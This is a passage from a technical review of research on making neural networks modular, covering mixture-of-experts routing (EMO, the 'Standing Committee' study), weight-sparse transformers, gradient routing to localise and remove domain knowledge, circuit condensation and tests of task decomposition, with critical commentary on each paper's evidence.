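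Part of the explanation is probably that finding the parity of 16 bits directly is extremely hard, whereas a network that already has the four simple answers only needs to combine them. Something else must also contribute, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite with the broader data, even though they have no later layer in which to combine the answers.

The result implies that some experts cannot practically be trained alone, even if the finished expert would be small. A researcher would have to train a general network first and then extract the expert from it. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need training on a large collection of text.

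### Entangled subtasks and a penalty that separates them

Extraction also had a problem. The researchers trained networks on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. They ranked the hidden neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on the first composite, and removed the least important. They retrained the pruned network for 1,000 steps, which is too few to learn a composite from scratch, so any skill that returned must have partly survived the pruning.

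Even after as much pruning as the first composite task allowed, the networks could often still recover some performance on the second. The two task families used different task bits, so the tasks did not require shared neurons. Entanglement also depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks the same pruning did remove the second skill. Ordinary training can therefore produce separate skills by chance, but not reliably.

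The remedy was a group-lasso penalty, which makes it cheaper to use a few neurons than many. The training loss becomes

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ holds all the weights into and out of one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a skill uses two neurons whose weights each have a length (the square root in the formula) of 1. The penalty is 2. If a single neuron of length $\sqrt2$ could do the same work, the penalty would be only 1.41. The usual penalty on weights, the sum of their squares, is 2 in both cases and so gives no reason to prefer one neuron.

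After 10,000 more steps of training on the first composite with this penalty, the researchers could prune the network further than before, but they could not recover the second composite at any level of pruning. This training included no examples from the second family, so the penalty removed that skill because it was unused. The method is useful for making a narrow model, but it produces one expert by discarding the other and does not divide a network into two.

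### Pruning and distillation in a language model

To make a small model for a real domain, Python code, Michaud and colleagues then pruned neurons and residual-stream dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B and retrained the rest on Python files. They compared this with training a new small model on the same kind of files and with distillation, in which a new small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one (here Llama-3.1-8B). For a given size and loss, pruning needed much less data than either alternative. It also beat distillation at recognising handwritten even digits.

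But after moderate retraining, pruning components at random worked about as well as pruning the ones with the lowest estimated importance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with trained weights rather than from locating the Python skill. The researchers conclude that the relevant features don't appear to be located in a set of "Python" neurons, or at least not in one they can find with their scoring method. They did not tune the training settings or check what the pruned models could still do outside Python.

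### EMO: experts that serve whole documents

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the router tends to choose experts by type of word, such as prepositions or proper names. Prepositions appear in every domain, so the model needs the preposition experts for all domains.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the training so that all the tokens in a document have to share a limited pool of experts. Most documents stick to one subject, so experts that often appear in the same pool can specialise in that subject together. No one has to label the documents by domain. The router first gives each token $t$ a probability $p_t(i)$ for every expert $i$. EMO averages these over the $T$ tokens in the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

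$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Each token then chooses from this pool only. Its probabilities for experts outside $\mathcal{D}$ become zero, and the others are rescaled to add up to one:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

For instance, take a document of three tokens, four experts, a pool of two, and one active expert per token:

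| Token | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "integral" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| "of" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | D | B |
| "sine" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | A | A |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.27** | **0.13** | **0.20** | | |

The pool contains experts A and B. Expert D would normally handle "of", but it is outside the pool, so the token goes to B with a rescaled probability of 0.75. Training then makes B better at handling "of" in mathematical text.

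Two further choices made the method work. With a fixed pool size, the model did badly when it later had to run with a different number of experts. EMO therefore draws $d$ at random for each document, anywhere from the number of experts active per token to the full number available. The other choice concerns load balancing, a standard extra loss that stops the router from sending everything to a few experts:

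$$L_{\text{LB}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts the router can choose from, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average probability. Engineers usually compute this over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts and so works against the pool. Wang and colleagues computed it over a much larger set of documents, so a mathematics document can use a few experts as long as other documents use the rest.

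They trained a model on 1 trillion tokens. It has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, and 128 experts in each layer. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture of experts with the same architecture on the same data. The scores below are for the full models.

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
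|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO is slightly worse than the standard model on four of the five rows, and they are the same four at both training lengths. This suggests a small but real loss in performance, although the paper says that EMO matches the standard model.

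The benefit appears when most of the experts are gone. For each subject area in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ranked the experts by their average routing probability on a few examples, kept the top ones in each layer, and deleted the others:

| Experts kept | Drop for EMO | Drop for the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

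A standard model that loses 15 points from its MMLU score of 42.4 does barely better than guessing, which scores 25%. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not fix this. In a comparison using the shorter training runs, EMO's subsets matched or outperformed separate models of the same size trained from scratch. This is good evidence that training determines whether small subsets of experts are enough for a domain.

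The experts in the two models also specialise differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's groups matched kinds of word. The researchers also compared average expert use across 24 kinds of web page. On a scale where 1 means identical use, the similarity between most pairs was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in the later layers.

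EMO does not provide a disjoint factorisation, because every domain uses the same attention layers and one expert in each layer is always active. The subsets for different domains can also share other experts. Wang and colleagues tested whether a subset is enough for a domain, but not whether deleting it would remove that domain and leave the others intact. They suggest selective removal, such as switching off experts for gambling or adult content, as future work.

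Adding the pool rule only during a final phase of a standard model's training produced some modularity, but less than training with it from the start. This fits the poor results from converting ordinary dense models into mixtures of experts. The researchers also retrained a subset of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the retrained subset alone.

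The closest earlier project is ModuleFormer, which also aimed at experts that work in isolation. Its training objective maximises the mutual information between tokens and experts, which is high when the model uses all its experts equally overall but chooses decisively for each token. The model can still choose different experts for every token in a document, so a whole task may need most of them. In Wang and colleagues' reproduction, ModuleFormer did no better than a standard mixture of experts and degraded badly with fewer than 40% of its experts. Wang and colleagues developed a rival method, so their reproduction deserves some caution, but they say it agrees with ModuleFormer's own published results, which had compared it only with dense models.

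### Weight-sparse transformers

EMO separates large blocks but leaves the inside of each block as tangled as before. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead limited the number of connections throughout the network. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the share of weights they kept from 100% to a target, about one in 1,000 for the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

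To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned a mask over the model's smallest units, such as single neurons and single attention-head channels, and mean-ablated the units it removed. The remaining units form the circuit, and its size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between them.

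A less capable model might have smaller circuits because it does less, so the researchers compared a dense and a sparse model with the same pretraining loss. For each task, they found the smallest circuit in each model that reached a given loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given loss. Ablating these circuits while leaving the rest of the network in place severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

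Some of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring circuit size in edges. A dense model has 100 edges between ten neurons and the ten channels they read from, while a sparse model may have only a few. A task could therefore have a smaller circuit in the sparse model even if it needed just as many neurons.

The circuits were simple enough for people to work out by hand. The one for closing strings has nine edges. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its kind, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make those mistakes, which is better evidence for the circuit than its score on the original task.

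Small circuits can still overlap with others. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges. Gao and colleagues also found that in harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over units that do other things. Weight sparsity therefore strongly supports the claim that many tasks can have small subcircuits, but gives less support to the claim that a network can divide into experts with no shared parts.

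A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. When the total number of weights was held constant, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but worsened the pretraining loss. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a related architecture intended to close this efficiency gap.

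Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect, and they describe the approach as preliminary.

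### Gradient routing: choosing where a skill is learned

The methods so far make separation more likely but leave training to decide which part does what. Gradient routing lets the researcher choose. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. For each piece of training data, a mask determines which parts of the network may learn from it. If $a$ is the activation of some part and $m$ is its mask, the part passes on

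$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the learning signal. The sum always equals $a$, so the network's output stays the same. With $m=1$ the part learns normally, and with $m=0$ it learns nothing from that example through this activation.

In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the images. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. It succeeded for 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The training had split the representation cleanly in two, although the network still used a single decoder for both halves. Ordinary training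 would not have produced this split, since even a network trained on only one of the two sets of digits learns numbers from which a decoder can rebuild the other set.

The usual procedure for language models is to add new neurons, direct what the model learns from certain text into them, and delete them after training. Cloud and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, aiming to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When they had labelled all the forest stories, leaving those stories out of the training data was the most robust method. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did, though it also made the model worse at other stories.

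They attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Suppose the new neurons have learned from labelled forest stories to predict words such as "oak". When an unlabelled forest story appears, those neurons already predict "oak" well, so little error remains for the rest of the network to learn from, and it gains less forest knowledge from the story. With filtering, by contrast, the network learns normally from every forest story that the filter misses.

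A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, separated knowledge less cleanly. The researchers selected 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and directed the training updates from these words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general text by 1.94, so the neurons held much more than knowledge of virology. After brief retraining on general text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and only 0.03 above it on general text. The lasting damage was mostly to virology, but this separation depended on retraining the network after the deletion.

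Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by also training the rest of the network to work alone. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. The rules were:

| Text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| labelled as biology | the whole network | only the reserved part |
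| labelled as another subject | everything except the reserved part | everything except the reserved part |
| unlabelled | the whole network | the whole network |

After training, they set the reserved part to zero. At any given loss on general text, the resulting model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, including one whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Using the method was equivalent to wasting about 5 or 6% of the training compute. The removal was also harder to reverse than that of a standard unlearning method applied after training. Retraining the model until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 13 million after unlearning.

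Shilov and colleagues tested absorption directly with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, in which Spanish was the skill to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Outside its Spanish part, the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Less Spanish leaked in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights. Without masking, most of the weight changes from Spanish text were still in the Spanish part, as absorption predicts.

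These experiments each isolate one skill. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable experts with a method called GRAM. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module for every labelled domain, and its output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0. The core is always on. Text from a labelled domain runs through the core and its own module. It always trains the module, but trains the core only some of the time, with a probability that the researcher sets. A higher probability makes the model better at the domain but the separation worse. General text trains the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core's performance does not depend on which modules are present.

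Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same loss, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one. On children's stories with four removable topics, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, and the filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic whose module was off, GRAM scored 0.61, and the filtered model trained without that topic scored 0.65.

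Neither figure is near zero, because most of what it takes to predict a story about one topic also applies to stories about others. That shared knowledge belongs in the core. In the ten-neuron example, the core would hold the shared neurons 3 and 4, and each task's module would hold that task's other neurons. GRAM's modules share no weights with each other, which makes each skill removable, but no module works without the core.

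The method also worked with 20 story topics, and with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. Switching on several modules at once did not reduce performance. From 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM stayed close to data filtering, and the gap on removed skills widened as models grew. One GRAM run replaced five filtered runs. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. It routes gradients into added adapters while the pretrained network stays frozen, so it separates only what the model learns in the new training.

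### Retraining a finished model to shrink a circuit

Most developers already have a trained model and will not pretrain it again. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, describes a way to concentrate one behaviour of such a model into a smaller circuit. The goal resembles the search for the smallest mask, except that some weights can now change as well:

$$\min_{z,\,\theta} \sum_e z_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \ge \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \le 1.05$$

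Here $z$ is the mask over edges, and $\theta$ is a small low-rank adapter added to the frozen weights. The first condition protects accuracy on the behaviour. In the second, $\rho$ is the adapted model's perplexity on other text divided by the original's, so the condition limits damage to the model's general performance.

In each round, the program ranks the remaining edges by estimated importance and cuts the lowest 30%. It then trains the adapter to reproduce the original model's output probabilities through the edges that are left. Training on the correct answers instead might teach the adapter a new way to do the task through those edges. If the result violates either condition on held-out data, the program undoes the round and tries a cut half as large.

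Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours, including indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the one the strongest standard method found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. Condensing one behaviour did not typically shrink the circuits for the other three.

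Smaller circuits are easier to check. Senthil Kumar could test every possible subset of edges in 19 of them, and 11 had no smaller subset that still worked. But the circuits belong to a modified model, and it is harder to determine whether they still describe the original.

Much of the evidence suggests that the condensed circuit does the task in roughly the same way as the original model. The two gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples. Nearly all of the condensed circuit's edges were also in the larger circuit that a standard search found in the original. In 10 of the 11 settings where Senthil Kumar could make the comparison, the condensed circuit also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an unmodified circuit of the same size did. This last result is the most informative, because a circuit that had learned the task in a new way would not necessarily make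 the same errors.

The procedure also loses part of the original mechanism and some general performance. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads with specific roles in GPT-2's indirect object identification. The condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them among those 26. It leaves out an entire stage of the published mechanism and three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the primary ones fail, so it can't be used to explain how the original model copes with damage. The adapted models also performed worse in general, and their perplexity rose by a median of 9% on Wikipedia text that the procedure had not used for its checks.

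The published mechanism predicts how GPT-2's answer should change when a researcher alters the signal from a certain group of heads. The prediction was right 93% of the time for the condensed circuit, 73.5% for an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model, and 64.5% for the full unmodified model. Senthil Kumar presents this as support for the condensed circuit. But it also means the condensed circuit follows the published mechanism much more closely than GPT-2 does, so retraining seems to have removed other processes that contribute to GPT-2's answers.

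Condensation is therefore a good way to find which connections matter most, but it does not show that the original model can do the task with those connections alone. The same search needed about seven times as many edges when the weights were frozen.

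## Do different tasks use separate parts of a network?

A network can divide into task experts only if its tasks rely on different parts, and experiments so far have given mixed results. Two circuits for the same Boolean expressions shared many of their edges, while networks that learned addition twice used almost entirely different weights each time. The parity networks used overlapping parts for two families of tasks in some runs and separate parts in others.

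Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as a part and how they test for separation. A part may be a whole expert in a mixture-of-experts model, a single neuron, or a direction that runs across many neurons. To test for separation, some researchers compare which parts are most active on each task, some learn a mask for each task and compare the masks, and some remove the parts behind one task and measure how much performance on another drops. These tests can give different answers for the same network.

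### The same experts for law and mathematics

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the routers in three mixture-of-experts models send questions from different domains to different experts. They used the questions in MMLU and sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law.

The researchers recorded the routing weight $G_i(x)$ of every expert $i$ at the last token of each question $x$, and averaged it over all the questions $D_\tau$ in a domain:

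$$c_{i,\tau} = \frac{1}{|D_\tau|}\sum_{x \in D_\tau} G_i(x)$$

A domain's top experts are the $k$ with the highest averages, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the top experts of different domains.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | $k$ | Average overlap | Lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
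| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

When $k$ is 8, a Jaccard index of 0.87 means two domains share about seven and a half of their top eight experts. Two random sets of eight from Qwen3's 128 experts would share half an expert on average. Even the lowest figure, 0.53, is far above chance. It must be an average, since two sets of eight have an index of 0.45 if they share five experts and 0.60 if they share six. Some pairs of domains therefore share five or fewer.

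DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts that run on every token. These are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts can specialise, but its routed experts overlap as much as those in the other two models.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the core of this shared group the Standing Committee. To be a candidate, an expert must rank among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine). The committee is made up of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and consistency of rank. In the layers they list, it has two to five members, which together receive about 30% to 70% of the routing weight. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5%.

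They also tested whether the committee matters by blocking its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to 12% with the committee blocked in layer 2, to 9% in layer 10 and to 3% in layer 26. The share of questions it failed to answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. With the layer-26 committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers it gave were correct, although guessing would get 25% right. The damage therefore went beyond lost subject knowledge, and may have included the ability to answer in the right form. But the researchers did not systematically compare this with blocking random experts, or other experts that run equally often. Blocking the experts that carry most of a layer's routing weight could be harmful regardless of what they do.

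### What the averages leave out

Averaging weights over a domain favours experts with a small weight on every question over experts with a large weight on a few. Suppose a layer gives a general expert a weight of 0.3 on every question and the other 0.7 to one specialist. There are four specialists for areas of mathematics and four for areas of law, and each area has the same number of questions. The general expert then averages 0.3 in both domains, while each specialist averages 0.175 in its own. Comparing only the top expert in each domain gives an overlap of 1, even though a specialist has the larger weight on every question. Comparing the top five gives 1/9, or 0.11, because the general expert is the only one of the nine that both lists include.

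Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the top six or eight experts. Averaging could therefore produce an overlap of 0.87 only if a layer has several general experts or very narrow specialists. Narrow specialists are plausible because the biomedical domain alone combines anatomy, genetics, virology, nutrition and other subjects. If ten subjects contribute equally, an expert that receives 40% of the weight on virology and none elsewhere averages only 4%.

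Reading only the last token may matter more, because multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, for example with the word "Answer". Routers in standard models respond strongly to the kind of word, as the comparison with EMO showed, so identical endings would tend to go to the same experts in all nine domains. Attention does bring information about the question to the last token, and the router could use it. But experts used only for the technical terms earlier in the question aren't counted. Wang, Xu and colleagues also report evidence from web text, which has no standard ending, so the prompt format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

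Their case study of individual tokens suggests that such specialists exist. Words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee members across domains, whereas chemical symbols and financial jargon were spread over many experts. The committee is also less fixed than its name implies. When the researchers repeated the analysis of OLMoE with $k = 6$ instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained, and with $k = 4$ the figure was 17%.

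The study is good evidence that standard mixture-of-experts models rely on a shared core, but weaker evidence that the remaining experts don't specialize. It would help to split the questions from one domain into two random halves and measure the overlap between their top experts. If that overlap were also about 0.87, the subject would make no difference to the top experts. If it were close to 1, the half an expert not shared between domains would reflect a real difference between them.

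### One smaller network per class

Two domains can share their most active experts and still each need different ones, so a stricter test must check what each part can do. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for classifiers, which score every class and choose the one with the highest score. The method makes one copy of the network per class and learns a mask for each copy. Each masked copy only has to supply the score for its own class, and the combined model chooses the class whose copy gives the highest score.

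They call a network decompositional if the combined model behaves like the original and the copies differ enough from each other. If $S_k$ is the set of units that copy $k$ keeps and $S$ is the full set, the conditions are

$$\Pr\big[\text{combined} \neq \text{original} \,\big|\, x \text{ near a boundary}\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|} \le \gamma, \qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|} \le 1 - \eta$$

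with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.3$. The combined model may disagree with the original on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary, no two copies may have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5, and every copy must lose at least 30% of its units.

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the smallest change can switch the predicted class. Lee and colleagues focus on it because two models can have similar overall accuracy and still differ on inputs near the boundary. Since nobody can compute the distance to the boundary directly, they use the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. They count the 20% of examples with the smallest margins as near the boundary. If two models disagreed on 10% of these examples and agreed on all the others, they would disagree on only 2% of the full set.

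The SAVED method also generates its own difficult inputs. It starts from an ordinary input and follows the gradient until the network's prediction changes. The changed input may lie far beyond the boundary, so SAVED repeatedly tests the midpoint between two inputs with different predictions and keeps the half where the prediction changes. If the boundary is 30% of the way along, the midpoints are at 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%. Ten steps shrink the gap to less than a thousandth of its original length. SAVED then learns the masks from these inputs and the ordinary data together, with the network's weights frozen. The final check uses the low-margin examples from the ordinary data.

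The table shows the results for masks that remove half of the neurons or channels.

| Network | Data | Disagreement near the boundary | Highest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | DBPedia-14 (text, 14 classes) | 5.2% | 0.36 | passes |
| BERT-small | AG News (text, 4 classes) | 21.3% | 0.40 | fails |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | above 10% | below 0.5 | fails |
| DeiT-small | CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | above 10% | below 0.5 | fails |

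Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers are the easiest to decompose and that vision networks are difficult. In both vision networks, masking whole channels or neurons gave distinct copies that made too many errors, while masking single weights could preserve the predictions but produced nearly identical copies. They attribute the difference to BERT storing what distinguishes the classes in small, class-specific groups of neurons, whereas vision networks spread this information over features that many classes share.

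That may be right, but one success in four settings is weak evidence of a general difference between language and vision, especially as BERT failed on AG News, where every class did badly, with disagreements between 18% and 31%. Lee and colleagues suggest that with only four classes, each has to cover a wider range of texts, which is hard for a copy with half the neurons. They also point out that the two text datasets differ in subject matter and vocabulary, so the number of classes may not be the cause. Even on DBPedia-14, where BERT succeeded, one class had a disagreement of 51%. The combined model still worked because the other copies' scores often corrected the result.

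The overlap condition is also weaker than it looks, because masks that each keep a random half of the units would pass its limit of 0.5. Two such masks would overlap by about ⅓ by chance, which is close to BERT's highest overlap of 0.36. The fourteen copies also cannot form a disjoint factorisation, since at most two halves of a network can avoid sharing units.

The overlap depended heavily on how the researchers looked for the masks. All the following results are for the same task and remove the same share of the network:

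| How the masks were found | Units masked | Disagreement | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned, all units start equal | neurons | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| learned, units with large weights start ahead | neurons | 12.7% | 0.92 |
| Wanda, a standard pruning method | single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |

Changing only the starting point of the search raised the overlap from 0.36 to 0.92. Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the activity they receive, kept almost the same half of the weights for every class and reproduced the original predictions best. The same classifier can therefore look almost entirely shared between classes or little more shared than chance, depending on how we choose which weights to keep. The low overlap shows that the classes can use different halves of the network, but not that they do so in the full network.

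Removing a class's units and testing the other classes would be more informative, but neither of the two main conditions requires it. Csordás and colleagues ran this kind of test on individual weights and found clear specialisation on CIFAR-10, the same images on which both vision networks failed here. The two results are compatible because a class can have a few weights of its own and share the rest, as AlexNet's categories do.

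### Separate directions in shared neurons

Tasks might also share all their neurons and still be separate, if each uses its own direction in the space of activations. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such directions. They take the list of activations $h$ in a layer, multiply it by a square matrix $Q$, and divide the resulting coordinates into three blocks:

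$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The blocks $z_A$ and $z_B$ should each support one function, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds everything else. What matters is how much freedom $Q$ has. A permutation only sorts the neurons into blocks. A rotation can mix neurons, but keeps all lengths and angles the same. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the space. For example, suppose function A needs the number $a$, function B needs the number $b$, and a layer has two neurons:

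| First neuron | Second neuron | Simplest map that separates $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $a$ | permutation: swap the neurons |
| $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ | $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ | rotation by 45 degrees |
| $a+b$ | $b$ | linear map: subtract the second neuron from the first |

In the middle row, ablating either neuron damages both functions, but after the rotation, a researcher can set $a$ to zero without affecting $b$. No rotation makes this possible in the last row, because the directions that give $a$ and $b$ are not perpendicular.

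In their experiments on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, Saha and colleagues train $Q$ so that a simple readout can do task A from $z_A$ alone and task B from $z_B$ alone. Each kind of map needs a different technique. Gradient descent cannot move from one permutation to another in small steps, so they learn a soft assignment of neurons to positions, using the same kind of repeated rescaling as DOT-MoE. For rotations they use the Cayley formula,

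$$Q = (I - K)(I + K)^{-1}, \qquad K^\top = -K$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every $K$ that satisfies the second equation gives a rotation, so training can adjust $K$ freely. For general linear maps, they limit the condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that $Q$ stretches any direction. Without this limit, $Q$ could magnify a tiny difference between two almost identical directions and make them look separate.

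The training only makes each block sufficient for its task. To test whether the network depends on the blocks, the researchers ablate one at every time step while the network runs:

$$h' = Q^{-1} M_A\, Q\, h$$

Here $M_A$ sets the coordinates in $z_A$ to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and $Q^{-1}$ converts the result back into activations. Repeating this operation on $z_B$ completes the test for a double dissociation. The researchers' dissociation index is high when each ablation harms its target task but does little damage to the other.

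Researchers trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks used to study cognition. In one task, called Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and in another, DM1, it must report which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1.

| How the network was split | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
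|---|---|---|
| neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| neurons, learned permutation | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons varied mainly in one of the two tasks, so sorting the neurons worked well. In the tanh networks only 30% did, and ablating them damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. An earlier study had concluded from similar measurements that tanh networks are not modular. The new results show that their directions are modular, although their neurons are not.

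An index of 0.47 is still lower than the softplus networks reached with single neurons, so the separation in the tanh networks is only partial. The search may also have missed better maps. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must have an index at least as high as the best rotation, but in the softplus networks the linear map the search found had a slightly lower one. Saha and colleagues say their optimisation is sensitive to its settings.

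Anti and DM1 are an easy pair to separate because they share no computational requirements. The experiment shows that unrelated tasks can occupy separate directions even when they share neurons, but it does not test related tasks, which are the most likely to depend on common mechanisms. Saha and colleagues found that the leftover block can contain information that helps with the tasks but is common to both or redundant.

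### Retrieval tests in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues used a different test for pretrained vision and language models, separating an image's content from its artistic style and a sentence's meaning from its grammar. They trained $Q$ on pairs that share only one of these properties, such as the same scene in two styles, or two sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. $Q$ learned to bring images with the same style close together in one block and those with the same content close together in the other.

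The researchers then searched each block for the nearest neighbours of an image. Every test image had 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. The style ratio below is the number of style matches among the 99 nearest neighbours in the style block, divided by the number of style matches among the 99 nearest in the content block. The content ratio is defined the same way, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. The results are for Swin-Base, a vision transformer.

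| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| general linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

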